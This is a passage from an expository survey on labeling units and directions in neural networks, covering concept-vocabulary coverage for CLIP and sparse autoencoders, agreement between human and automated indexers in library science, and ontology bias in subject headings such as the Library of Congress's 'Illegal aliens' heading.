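TextSpan consists of image descriptions written by ChatGPT, and SpLiCE consists of common words and two-word phrases from image captions. WordNet is a lexical database, and ConceptNet is a large network of general knowledge. ConceptNet gave the closest approximations whether the sum had 5, 10, 20 or 50 terms, and with all three methods of choosing the terms.

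Some of that advantage would appear even if the extra terms were meaningless, because a longer list offers more vectors to choose from. Better approximation is therefore weaker evidence of better coverage than it seems. Testing a control list of 1.35 million random vectors would show how much of the advantage comes from the list's length alone.

SpLiCE removes near-duplicate terms from its vocabulary, defined as those whose CLIP vectors have a similarity above 0.9. According to Gentile and colleagues, this erases distinctions such as the one between "cherry red" and "scarlet red". The loss hardly affects occurrence coverage, because "red" remains in the vocabulary, but it matters for a direction that responds to only one of the shades.

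Even a very long vocabulary may not contain the obvious word, or the method may not pick it. For one direction, the five terms from ConceptNet were "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". A reader can see from the five together that the direction has to do with pairs, although none of them is a good label by itself.

Unsafe content is the clearest case of a deliberate gap in a vocabulary. CLIP has directions related to nudity and violence, but nobody can find them by name using a list that omits those words. With ConceptNet, Gentile and colleagues located and suppressed such directions. The benefit was small. For unsafe image queries, the share of searches that ranked the matching safe caption in the top ten rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. For unsafe text queries, the rise was from 29.3% to 29.5%.

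Even 50 terms did not reproduce every direction exactly. Gentile and colleagues suspect that the remainder is partly noise with no human meaning, but a concept missing from the list would also leave a remainder. They also replaced the directions in CLIP's last layer with the approximations and found almost no loss of accuracy on four image-classification benchmarks, so the words captured what CLIP uses to tell apart flowers, cars and pets. Such benchmarks mostly test common concepts, so the result is closer to a measure of occurrence coverage than of concept coverage.

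### Erasing everything the words stand for

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, approach the problem from the other side. They erase every concept on the list from an image's activation and check whether the model still makes the same prediction. If it does, the model must have relied on something that the list doesn't contain, or the erasure failed. Their score is

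α = share of images whose prediction changes when all listed concepts are erased

Measuring coverage does not require a list of the model's concepts. One study began with about 13,000 frequent words from image captions and cut them to 1,500 by removing function words and near-duplicates. It then tested shorter lists on CLIP, used as a classifier for ten kinds of animals and objects.

With the 50 concepts that were on average most strongly present in the images, α was 0.875 for one erasure method and below 0.5 for the other two. With 150 concepts, α was at least 0.75 for all three. Lists of 250 or more gave the highest scores. When Canizales and colleagues instead ordered the concepts by their frequency in captions, α was below 0.375 for two of the methods with 150 concepts, and it took 650 concepts to reach 0.75.

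A list of words chosen for their relevance to the images thus performed as well as one more than four times as long. Oikarinen and Weng's experiment with class names suggested the same. But the method of erasure also matters a lot, since the scores for 50 concepts differed even though the words were identical.

A high α is weaker evidence of good coverage than a low α is of poor coverage. CLIP's shared space has 512 dimensions here, so erasing 150 directions removes a good part of any activation, whatever the words mean. In the study, two of the most widely applicable explanations for satellite images of annual crops that CLIP classified correctly were "fairy" and "coal". Erasing a word's direction can evidently change a prediction even when the word is not a good description of what the model uses.

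Longer lists also take more time to search. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added concept, so Canizales and colleagues usually had to limit their searches. Trying all single concepts and pairs with their slowest erasure method took nearly two hours for 150 concepts and about ten hours for 500. They describe the ideal size and content of a vocabulary as an open problem.

### A short list for each prediction

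If relevance matters this much, a method could write a new list for every case. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) does this with TEXTER, a method that explains single predictions of image classifiers. TEXTER finds the units that contributed most to a prediction, generates an image that activates them strongly, and searches a "concept bank" for the best-matching descriptions. By default, the bank holds 130 descriptions for each predicted class. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name, and a model that takes the image as input adds the other 30.

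The bank contains the features that these two models list as typical of the class or describe in the picture. If a classifier recognizes horses by a photographer's watermark, but the bank only describes manes, hooves and meadows, TEXTER will return the closest of those descriptions and miss the watermark. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot retrieve a concept missing from the bank, and that this can make explanations incomplete or biased.

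They suggest two warning signs: low similarity scores for every description, and unstable rankings. Both could reveal a gap where no description on the list closely matches the unit. These signs would probably not have helped with the harness unit, because "dog" matched it about as well as it matched a real dog detector.

A bank tailored to the class also makes wrong answers look plausible. Yamauchi and colleagues measured how well the chosen descriptions matched the generated image. For a standard network (ResNet-50) on ImageNet, TEXTER's choices scored 0.238 and three random descriptions from the bank scored 0.231. The gap was wider, 0.227 against 0.205, on pictures with several kinds of objects, where the bank combined descriptions for all the predicted classes. Such an explanation is therefore convincing partly because of the bank, and a reader who sees only the final three phrases can't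 tell how much the bank contributes.

### Words on the list that never get used

A word in the vocabulary is of little use if the probing dataset has no good examples of it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, with two different parts of the Broden dataset. Sixty neurons received very different labels, including one that was labeled "pool table" with the first part and "horse" with the second.

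The two sets contain different images, with dogs appearing in 12% of one set and 0.5% of the other. The annotators' names also differ, such as "plant" and "potted plant", so the experiment changed the vocabulary and the images together. Whichever difference caused the result, a list can cover much less in use than it appears to.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also studied how many concepts people can handle. They showed 125 participants images with explanations that used either example images or 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants who got concepts marked which ones were present and then guessed the model's prediction.

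| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognized | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants took longer and overlooked more when they were shown more concepts, and their guesses did not improve. When asked, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers recommended using fewer than 32, while some methods at the time used more than a thousand.

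This limit applies to a single explanation, not to the vocabulary behind it, so a vocabulary can contain many thousands of concepts, if good coverage takes that many, while each explanation uses only a few. The Medical Subject Headings contain about 30,000 terms, but a typical article gets about a dozen. Similarly, Canizales and colleagues used vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, and in most cases ten or fewer short explanations were enough to account for every image they were studying.

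Nobody can read through a vocabulary of a million terms to check whether the right one is there, so people depend on the scoring rule or a search to find it. A longer vocabulary also gives the scoring rule more chances to pick a wrong term that happens to fit, as with the "fire_hydrant" unit. Shortening the results for human readers tends to remove rare cases first. Canizales and colleagues found that a few explanations applied to many images and a great many applied to only a handful, so someone who reads just the top ten will see few of the rarer ones.

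### Concepts that never get a direction

A feature dictionary has gaps as well. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic measured some of them in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions, on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no full list of the model's concepts, so they used categories whose members are known: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

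Elements whose names came up often in the training data almost always had a direction in the SAE, and elements whose names came up rarely did not. A concept had an even chance of getting a direction when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of active directions. In the largest SAE, only about 12 million of the 34 million directions were ever active. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion active directions.

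The SAE had no directions for some of the information the model could recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found directions for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

Frequency matters because SAE training minimizes the average error over the data. If a concept occurs in a fraction p of the data and giving it its own direction would reduce the error by g each time, the average error falls by p · g. With g = 1, a concept that occurs once in a million tokens lowers the average by 0.000001. Splitting a concept that occurs once in a thousand tokens into two finer versions might reduce the error by only 0.01 each time, but it would lower the average by 0.00001, ten times as much. An SAE with a limited number of directions would therefore split the common concept before giving the rare one a direction. This resembles literary warrant, although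 no one chose it as a principle.

Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) state the limit on capacity formally in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. For every concept to have its own unit, there must be at least as many units as concepts. In the example with a million concepts, an SAE with 16,384 directions could give separate directions to at most 1.6% of them. If those were the most common concepts, they would still account for 71% of occurrences.

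This limit doesn't apply to combinations of directions. The same SAE has about 134 million possible pairs of directions, and Zhang and colleagues argue for treating groups of units as the carriers of concepts. But the usual pipeline labels one direction at a time, so a concept that the SAE represents only by a combination will not get its own label, even if the vocabulary contains the right word.

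A direction can also miss some occurrences of its own concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. For example, they found a direction for words beginning with "s" that stayed inactive on "short", because a separate direction for "short" was active instead. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the penalty on active directions, which is larger when both the general and the specific direction are active than when only the specific one is. The direction for words beginning with "sta" that apparently missed "state" looks like another case. Someone who counts labels would still consider such a concept covered.

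Later comparisons between SAEs suggest that any single feature dictionary is incomplete. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted directions from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some duplicated directions the smaller SAE already had, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 directions shared only about 30% of them. Combining several SAEs might therefore improve coverage, though directions that appear in only one could be artifacts.

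An SAE's training data are easier to change than its size. If a concept's frequency in the training data determines whether the SAE learns it, that would explain why training on chat-formatted text helped SAEs find a direction for refusal. But changing the data only works for concepts that researchers already suspect are there, because they have to know which data to add.

To be found, a concept needs both a direction in the feature dictionary and a word in the vocabulary. Suppose that 60% of a model's concepts have a direction and 70% have a word. If the two were unrelated, 42% would have both. Depending on how they overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It is probably toward the upper end, because common concepts are more likely to have a direction and also more likely to have a word. For the same reason, many rare concepts lack both, so neither a longer word list nor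 a larger SAE would be enough on its own to find them.

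## Agreement between labelers

A concept can be hard to find even when it has a direction in the feature dictionary and a word in the vocabulary, because the labeler may pick another word. *Indexing Consistency* (Reich and Biever, 1991) gives an example from two agricultural databases whose shared list of terms included both "planting date" and "sowing date". Indexers for one database assigned "planting date" to an article, while indexers for the other assigned "sowing date" to the same article. A reader who searches both databases for "planting date" will find the article in only one.

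If labelers often differ like this, a search of the labels will miss units even when coverage is perfect. Librarians have studied this problem since the 1960s as indexing consistency, the degree to which two indexers, or one indexer on two occasions, give a document the same terms.

### Two measures

Suppose one indexer assigns a terms to an article, another assigns b terms, and c of the terms are the same. The two usual measures are

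Hooper's measure = c / (a + b − c)

Rolling's measure = 2c / (a + b)

Hooper's measure divides the number of shared terms by the number of distinct terms that the two indexers used. Rolling's divides it by the average number of terms per indexer. If the indexers assign 10 and 8 terms and share 6, they used 12 distinct terms and averaged 9 each. Agreement is then 6/12, or 50%, by Hooper's measure and 6/9, or 67%, by Rolling's.

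The same pair of indexers can therefore look mediocre or fairly good depending on the formula. Rolling's figure is higher than Hooper's unless agreement is zero or perfect. For a single pair, a Hooper score H converts to a Rolling score of 2H/(1 + H), so readers can approximately convert most studies to the same scale.

Hooper's measure is intersection over union, the score that Network Dissection uses, but computed over terms instead of pixels. Rolling's measure is the F1 score, which researchers often use to evaluate machine learning classifiers.

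Neither measure can reach 100% if the indexers assign different numbers of terms. If one indexer assigns 26 terms and the other assigns 4, Hooper's measure cannot exceed 4/26, or about 15%, even when the longer list includes every term on the shorter one.

### When people choose their own words

People seldom pick the same word for an object when they have no list of terms to choose from. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the probability that two people favored the same term was below 0.20.

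*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reviews this work and puts the probability that two people choose the same word for a computer command at 0.07 to 0.18. To delete a file, people might try "remove", "erase", "kill" or "trash". A system that accepted only one person's word would reject more than 80% of other people's first attempts. Even with 20 synonyms per command, the success rate was only about 80%. Synonyms also made the words ambiguous. In an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time.

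Library students agreed somewhat more when labeling books. *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access* (Bates, 1996) describes a 1954 experiment in which 340 students suggested subject headings for six books. They produced an average of 62 different headings per book, even though at least one book, *The Complete Dog Book*, had an obvious subject. Bates calculates that the most popular heading for each book received 29% of the suggestions on average.

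People's search terms vary just as much. Bates also cites a study in which pairs of experienced searchers wrote queries for the same request. In 56% of the 800 comparisons, no more than a quarter of the pair's terms overlapped. A researcher who searches unit labels for "deception" may likewise miss relevant units because the labeler wrote "lying" or "misleading claims".

People converge on names when they talk to each other. In Brennan's experiments, people in different conversations chose the same term for a common object only 10% of the time. But partners who had settled on a detailed name for a picture kept it about half the time, even once a shorter name would have been enough.

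People also adopt words from computers. In a simulated database system, users who asked about a "college" might get an answer about a "school". Users adopted the system's word at the next opportunity in 37% of cases when typing and 58% when speaking. Labelers who can see each other's answers will probably agree more for the same reason, without having learned anything new about what they are labeling.

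### When indexers share a list

Labelers agree more when they use a controlled list, but their agreement stays well below 100%. *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency* (Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, 2011) reports that past studies found agreement ranging from about 10% to 60%, and concludes that inconsistency is inherent in indexing.

In one of the larger early studies, *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (1983), Funk and Reid found 760 articles that were in the database twice, each with two sets of headings. The indexers had no reason to take special care, because the duplicates existed before the study. The first column of figures in the table below gives the results in Hooper's measure, as reported in *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017). The other two columns compare human indexers with the Medical Text Indexer, software that the US National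 Library of Medicine introduced in 2002 to suggest headings.

| Type of term | Two human indexings (1983) | Humans and software, all journals (2014) | Humans and software, selected journals (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check tags | 74.7% | 62.0% | 70.9% |
| Places | 56.6% | 41.5% | 57.2% |
| Other main headings | 48.2% | 35.2% | 48.9% |
| All of these | 55.4% | 40.9% | 54.0% |

Check tags cover routine facts such as species, sex and age group. Indexers choose them from a short list and must consider them for every article, which probably explains the high agreement. Agreement was lowest for the other main headings, which describe what an article is about. Funk and Reid also found that indexers were more consistent about an article's central concepts than about peripheral ones, and less consistent when they added subheadings.

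Reich and Biever found much lower agreement in agriculture. They compared the terms that two organizations, one American and one British, had assigned to 185 articles from an agronomy journal and 51 from an animal nutrition journal. By Rolling's formula, agreement was 24% for the agronomy articles and 45% for the nutrition articles. Hooper's formula would give about 13% and 29%.

The gap in agreement between the journals came mainly from the number of terms assigned. The organizations shared an average of 2.2 terms per article for the first journal and 2.6 for the second, but each assigned about nine terms per article in the first and fewer than six in the second.

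The agricultural indexers' list contained 48,000 terms, many of them near-equivalents. Reich and Biever conclude that consistency seems harder to achieve as a vocabulary becomes more specific. If so, the long lists that improve coverage also make it harder to guess which term a labeler chose. But the comparison with MEDLINE is rough, because the agricultural indexers worked for two organizations with different rules.

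The way a list presents its terms may also affect agreement. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva had 54 students and 9 professionals each index three abstracts with one of three versions of the same vocabulary. Agreement was 39.5% with a plain list, 27.7% with a hierarchy, and 29.8% with a hierarchy that included definitions. Only three professionals used each version, so their scores (55.7% for the plain list and 23.7% with definitions) are unreliable. The researchers suggest that definitions may have led indexers to follow the stated meanings instead of their preconceptions. If so, the indexers could have chosen better terms even though they agreed less.

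### Comparing people with software

The library selected these journals because the software did well on them, and the human indexers there started from the software's list, then added missing terms and removed wrong ones. This may help explain why, in the table, the software agreed with people in those journals about as well as two people agreed with each other.

Even for the other journals, the indexers' labels weren't independent of the software's, because indexers consulted its suggestions for 62% of articles in 2014. Mork and colleagues don't consider this a bias, since indexers could ignore the suggestions, but Brennan's experiments give some reason to doubt that.

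Mork and colleagues report that the software's F1 score rose from 38% in 2007 to 58% in 2014. The 1983 figure for agreement between people, 55.4%, was calculated with a different formula and is equivalent to an F1 score of about 71%. The software therefore matched people less well than people matched each other, though comparing 58% directly with 55.4% would suggest the opposite.

Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023), in *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, used 20 records from the year 2000 so that MTI would not have influenced the human indexing. They ran the titles and abstracts through a public version of MTI from 2011. For an article on hypertensive emergencies, MTI assigned 26 terms and the human assigned 4. MTI's list covered all four and the two lists don't contradict each other, but Hooper's measure is at most 15% because one list is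 so much longer.

Such comparisons are now harder to make with new records because software indexes them first. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, find that about a third of records still need human curation. A corrected record will tend to agree with the software wherever the curator saw no reason to change the indexing.

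### Why labelers disagree

Labelers sometimes disagree about which features of a text matter. In the Chen study, the human assigned 13 terms to an article on genetic counseling, and the software assigned only 4 of those. It left out "Ethics, Nursing", although the abstract mentions ethical concerns. Similarly, two people who read the same excerpts can label a unit differently if one notices the topic and the other notices the tone.

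The human indexer also had more information, because MEDLINE's human indexers read the full article while the software uses only the title and abstract. Five of the missing terms were check tags for groups that don't appear in the abstract, such as children and pregnant women. Two labelers of the same unit may likewise disagree because they see different samples of the text that activates it.

Labelers also choose different levels of detail. For one article in Reich and Biever's sample, the British indexers wrote "rumen gases" and the American ones listed the three gases by name. For another, the British listed five species of grass and the Americans gave only the botanical family. Neither group was wrong, but a comparison of exact terms counts these as complete mismatches.

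Near-synonyms produce mismatches even when labelers mean the same thing. In Reich and Biever's examples, articles about how plants respond to cold had terms such as "cold injury", "winter hardiness", "cold resistance" and "winter survival", so a searcher has to try them all. Reich and Biever would have preferred the list to group such terms and let indexers use only one of them.

The last cause of disagreement is a labeler's own policy. The American organization required scientific names for crops before harvest and common names afterward, contrary to the shared list's instructions. Searchers usually couldn't see such rules. In automated labeling, the prompt sets the rules. Prompting for a short phrase can produce a different label than prompting for a full explanation, even if the labeling model detects the same pattern both times.

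A list of equivalents can match near-synonyms, and a hierarchy can connect broad terms to narrow ones, but neither helps when labelers disagree about what matters. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva gave half credit when one term was a more specific version of the other. In their example, two indexers assigned three and four terms, with one exact match ("librarianship") and one partial match ("biomedical journals" and "scientific journals"). Counting only exact matches gives an agreement of 1/6, or 17%. Half credit for the partial match raises it to 1.5/5.5, or 27%.

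### Agreeing on the wrong label

Funk and Reid measured consistency because they saw no single correct way to index an article, so nobody can measure correctness directly. But consistency is only a partial substitute. If three labelers each get 30% of units wrong and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on only 2.7% of units, so a unanimous label deserves some trust.

The calculation fails when the mistakes have a common cause. If three labelers are given the unit that responds to dog harnesses, and their list lacks "harness", all three may well choose "dog". Their agreement would then be 100%, even though the label's overlap with the unit's activations is only 0.29.

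Language models from different companies can share errors because they learn from much of the same text and may have the same habits of description. If they also see the same excerpts, they will make the same mistakes wherever those excerpts are misleading. Agreement between two such models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between labelers who worked from different data.

Repeated runs of an automatic method agree perfectly if nothing in the procedure is random, so rerunning the one that produced "fire_hydrant" would produce the same label. New images of hydrants revealed the problem because the method had not used them to choose the label.

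### Do labels for one unit agree?

The evidence on neural networks suggests that labels depend a good deal on the labeler and the examples shown. In Kim and colleagues' study, different language models often gave contradictory labels to the same direction. Nearly half of the neurons that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied received very different labels when the annotated images and their names changed.

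It is harder to say how well human experts agree. The three experts in Kim and colleagues' study each labeled a little under half of the directions as noise, but not necessarily the same ones. Two lists of that size could have no directions in common, while two chosen at random would share about a fifth of all directions.

For yes-or-no judgments like this one, researchers often correct for chance with a measure known as Cohen's kappa:

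kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two experts each pick 45% of directions at random and call them noise, they will agree on about 50% of all directions, counting those that both keep. Observed agreement of 80% would then give a kappa of about 0.6. Chance agreement matters much less when labelers choose from a list of 27,000 medical headings, because two random choices would almost never match.

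Hooper's measure needs some adapting to compare unit labels. Most methods give a unit a single label, so two labelers' agreement on a unit is either 0% or 100%. The synonyms "planting date" and "sowing date" would score 0%, the same as "planting date" and "football".

A better approach is to compare what the labels predict, by collecting the inputs that fit each label and applying Hooper's measure to the two sets. "Planting date" and "sowing date" would score close to 100%, and "planting date" and "football" close to 0%.

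A broad label and a narrow one can partly agree. In the harness example, 120 images show dogs and 44 show harnesses. If all 44 harness images also show dogs, the labels "dog" and "harness" have an agreement of 44/120, or 37%. The label "Korean and Japanese" on Neuronpedia and the longer one about Korean particles would probably also partly agree.

This comparison separates disagreement about wording from disagreement about meaning, but the result still depends on who or what decides which inputs fit a label. If a language model decides, the way it interprets the label affects the result.

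### When the units themselves differ

So far, the labelers have all described the same unit. If two researchers train separate SAEs, they may not have the same units to describe. To distinguish disagreement between labelers from differences between SAEs, a researcher can keep the SAE fixed and change the labeler, or compare the directions of two SAEs before labeling them.

Paulo and Belrose did the second when they compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. They found that 30% of directions were shared. If we treat two sets of directions like two indexers' terms, this figure corresponds to Rolling's measure, and Hooper's would be about 18%. They also saw limited overlap in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of SAE.

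Both problems reduce agreement when researchers compare lists of labels. If labelers gave matching labels to half of the shared directions, only 15% of the directions in each SAE would have a counterpart with the same label. Someone who saw only the labels might attribute most of the mismatch to the labelers, although differences between the SAEs would cause more of it.

Standard SAEs, which penalize large coefficients, were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. This held even when both used similar numbers of directions at a time. Researchers can therefore improve consistency somewhat by choosing the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose still recommend treating an SAE's directions as a useful way to break up activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

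In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about what survives a change of seed. For each direction, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained SAE. The stable directions carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

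In a synthetic model with known true features, different SAEs could find the same low-dimensional space but divide it into different directions. Unstable directions may therefore not be simply noise.

Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. One SAE might learn four directions, for midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., while another might learn directions for 3 a.m., 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. Every direction in one SAE would be at least 45 degrees from every direction in the other, and the labels would all differ. Yet both SAEs cover the same circle, and a researcher who compared each set of four directions as a whole would find the same feature.

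SAEs would look more consistent if we compared groups of directions instead of individual directions. But a researcher who labeled an SAE's directions one at a time might report a "noon" unit and miss that the model represents time as a circle.

The effect of unstable directions is also averaged over many inputs, and a small average can hide directions that matter a lot but are rarely active. If rare concepts are less likely to reappear, failing to find one in a single SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Training several SAEs with different seeds would be a better test.

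Neither stability nor agreement between labelers proves correctness. For example, a researcher could make an SAE's directions perfectly reproducible by choosing them at random once and never training them.

### What disagreement can reveal

When two labels disagree, researchers can compare them by checking the inputs for which their predictions differ. "Dog" and "harness" make the same prediction for the 44 images that show both, so those images don't help researchers choose between the labels. They make opposite predictions for the 76 images of dogs without harnesses. The unit is inactive on all 76, which is strong evidence against "dog".

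Labelers sometimes disagree because of the vocabulary. If labelers with the same list split between "dog" and "strap", and each label fits only some of the activating images, the list may lack the word they need. Labelers can also disagree because they used different versions of a list. In the Chen study, the software gave a 2000 article on nursing practice the heading "Climate Change", which the human indexer could not have used because the heading dates from 2010.

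Labelers can also disagree because a unit has several meanings. Suppose a unit is active on 22 recipes and 18 legal clauses. One labeler writes "recipes" and another writes "legal clauses". The two labels have almost no inputs in common, but together they cover all 40 activating excerpts, so the best description includes both. If most labelers wrote "recipes", choosing the most popular label would leave out the 18 legal clauses.

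If no combination of the labels accounts for the activations, the direction may be noise, or it may track something that none of the labelers recognized. More labelers with the same background are unlikely to show which is true, but new inputs or a labeler with different knowledge can help.

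## Ontology bias in lists of concepts

Ontology bias is a systematic slant in labels that comes from the categories, levels of detail and values built into a vocabulary. An ontology here is a scheme of what kinds of things there are and how they relate. Labelers who use the same list of concepts can agree with each other and still misdescribe a model in a predictable direction, because the list slants all their labels the same way.

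Two lists of concepts can have the same coverage but differ in ontology bias. Suppose a model has 800 features for objects and 200 for relations between people. One list has adequate terms for 70% of each group, while another has them for 85% of the object features and 10% of the relation features. Both lists cover 700 of the 1,000 features, but someone who used the second would conclude that the model represents hardly any relations between people.

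A list can also be slanted by the names it gives concepts, even when no concept is missing. The Library of Congress Subject Headings, which libraries around the world use, had a heading for illegal immigrants from 1980 onward. Readers could find books on the subject, but many objected to the heading's name, "Illegal aliens".

### The reader that a list assumes

In 1951, David Haykin of the Library of Congress set the rule that a subject heading should be the one the reader will look under. *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies* (Knowlton, 2005) traces the bias in the library's headings to this rule, because catalogers had to imagine the reader. According to a 1977 critique that Knowlton quotes, they imagined someone American or Western European, Christian, white, heterosexual and male.

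In *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971), the librarian Sanford Berman proposed changes to 225 Library of Congress subject headings. Knowlton found that by 2003 the Library had changed 39% of them almost exactly as Berman suggested and another 24% in part. Some of the rest reflected honest disagreement about the best term. The main remaining slant was that religious headings with no qualifier referred to Christianity, and history and geography headings with no qualifier referred to the United States.

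Some early critics of Berman replied that biased headings merely reflected biased books. A similar argument has some force for neural networks. CLIP learned from images and their captions, so a list of words from captions may share CLIP's biases and describe it fairly well. But people leave the obvious out of captions. Misra and colleagues (2016) point out in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* that people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A list of common phrases from captions could therefore include "green banana" and omit "yellow banana", even though an image network is trained on far more yellow ones.

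### Uneven detail

One of Berman's examples was the heading "Intelligence levels", which had subdivisions for five groups: Chinese, Javanese, Jews, Black people and Shilluks (a people of South Sudan). Books about any other group could go under the general heading, but only these five had their own subdivisions. The Library later allowed the same subdivision for any ethnic group. In 2003 the Library also had headings for criminals from about a dozen groups, but none for white criminals.

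In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of how classifications shape the work of people who use them, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that the International Classification of Diseases describes the dangers of life in rich countries in more detail than those elsewhere. The American version of its ninth revision had separate codes for falls from a chair, a wheelchair and a bed, but a single code for poisoning by any venomous snake or lizard.

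The ImageNet class names are just as uneven. Of the 1,000 names, 118 are dog breeds and only three are kinds of people: "baseball player", "groom" and "scuba diver". The ImageNet competition's organizers added the breeds to test whether networks could tell similar things apart, not to describe what networks learn.

Suppose a researcher uses these names to compare two networks with 50 units each. The first has a unit for each of 50 dog breeds, and the second has one for each of 50 social situations, such as a job interview, a quarrel and a wedding toast. The first network gets 50 different, accurate labels. The second gets labels such as "desk", "suit" and "microphone", because those are the items on the list that appear in the pictures. The researcher would conclude that the second network had learned about clothes and office equipment.

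### Some kinds of concept over others

Lists also tend to favor things over relations, functions and positions. About 70% of the synonym sets in WordNet, a lexical database, are nouns (82,115 of 117,659 in version 3.0), and ImageNet uses only nouns. Broden's categories, which range from objects to colors, don't cover "behind", "twice as large as" or "about to fall".

Medical indexers have long had to deal with relations between concepts. An article about blood clots caused by surgery and an article about surgery for blood clots could both receive the headings for surgery and thrombosis. MEDLINE's subheadings let an indexer mark thrombosis as the effect in the first article and as the condition treated in the second.

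Some units in language models track things that have no obvious noun. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Li found a unit in a text-predicting network that tracked the position within a line. Its value was high just after a line break and faded toward the end of the line. A method that matched this unit against a list of nouns would return whichever nouns often come early in a line. "Position in the line" is an ordinary English phrase, but someone compiling a list of topics is unlikely to include it.

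The same is true of units that matter for their effect on the output. A unit might raise the probability of a closing bracket, whatever the text inside the brackets is about. A list of subjects has no term for that effect, so the label will probably describe the subject of the example texts instead.

### Exclusive categories and forced hierarchies

Olson (1999), in *Exclusivity, Teleology and Hierarchy*, traces three presumptions of classical logic to Greek philosophy: that categories exclude one another, that things progress in a line toward a goal, and that some classes stand above others. Libraries have a practical reason for exclusive categories, because a single copy of a book about women in engineering has to be shelved either with engineering or with books about women. Subject headings are more flexible, since one book can have several.

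A method that gives each unit only its highest-scoring term can miss combinations of concepts. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction that represents a red apple. If the list contains only "apple" and "red", the method will choose one of them and lose the combination. To avoid this, Gentile and colleagues describe each direction with a weighted sum of terms.

A hierarchy causes a different problem when a model's groupings cut across the hierarchy's branches. Suppose a unit is active on all 60 pictures of pets in a dataset: 30 dogs, 20 cats and 10 hamsters. It is inactive on the 180 pictures of wolves, lions and other wild mammals. The concept list is a biological tree with a correct term for every animal.

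| Term | Pictures showing it | Of these, pictures that activate the unit | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 30 | 30 | 30/60 = 0.50 |
| cat | 20 | 20 | 20/60 = 0.33 |
| mammal | 240 | 60 | 60/240 = 0.25 |
| pet (not in the tree) | 60 | 60 | 60/60 = 1.00 |

The method labels the unit "dog". The tree contains an accurate description of every picture, but it groups animals by ancestry, while the unit responds to them according to how they live with people. WordNet avoids this particular mistake by listing "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal".

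The links in a hierarchy can also carry a judgment. The name "Homosexuality" is neutral, but in 1971 the Library of Congress's list referred readers to it from "Sexual perversion". Tignor's *Critical Cataloging* reproduces Berman's objection that this link branded homosexuality as worse than other relationships. Another link led from "Rogues and vagabonds" to "Gipsies". Changing the names alone would not have fixed either problem. The Library later removed both links.

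### Values carried by names

The Wikipedia article *Illegal aliens (Library of Congress Subject Heading)* describes the most public dispute over a name. In 2014, students and librarians at Dartmouth College asked the Library of Congress to replace "Illegal aliens" with "Undocumented immigrants". The Library refused, partly because legal reference works used the existing phrase.

In March 2016 the Library of Congress changed its mind about the subject heading "Illegal aliens" and planned to replace it with two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". IFLA, the international federation of library associations, reported that the Library had concluded the phrase had become pejorative. The Washington Times (2016) quotes the Library's reasoning that the heading should refer to living somewhere without authorization and should not describe people as illegal. Republicans in Congress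 tried to block the change, the first time Congress had interfered with a subject heading. The final law did not require the Library to keep the old wording, but it did require the Library to publish its process for changing headings.

In December 2021, the Library finally replaced the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". Two Republican senators called the decision Orwellian. ARLIS/NA, a society of art librarians, objected to keeping the word "illegal", which it considered disrespectful and, for people legally seeking asylum, inaccurate. Both new headings were still in use in March 2026.

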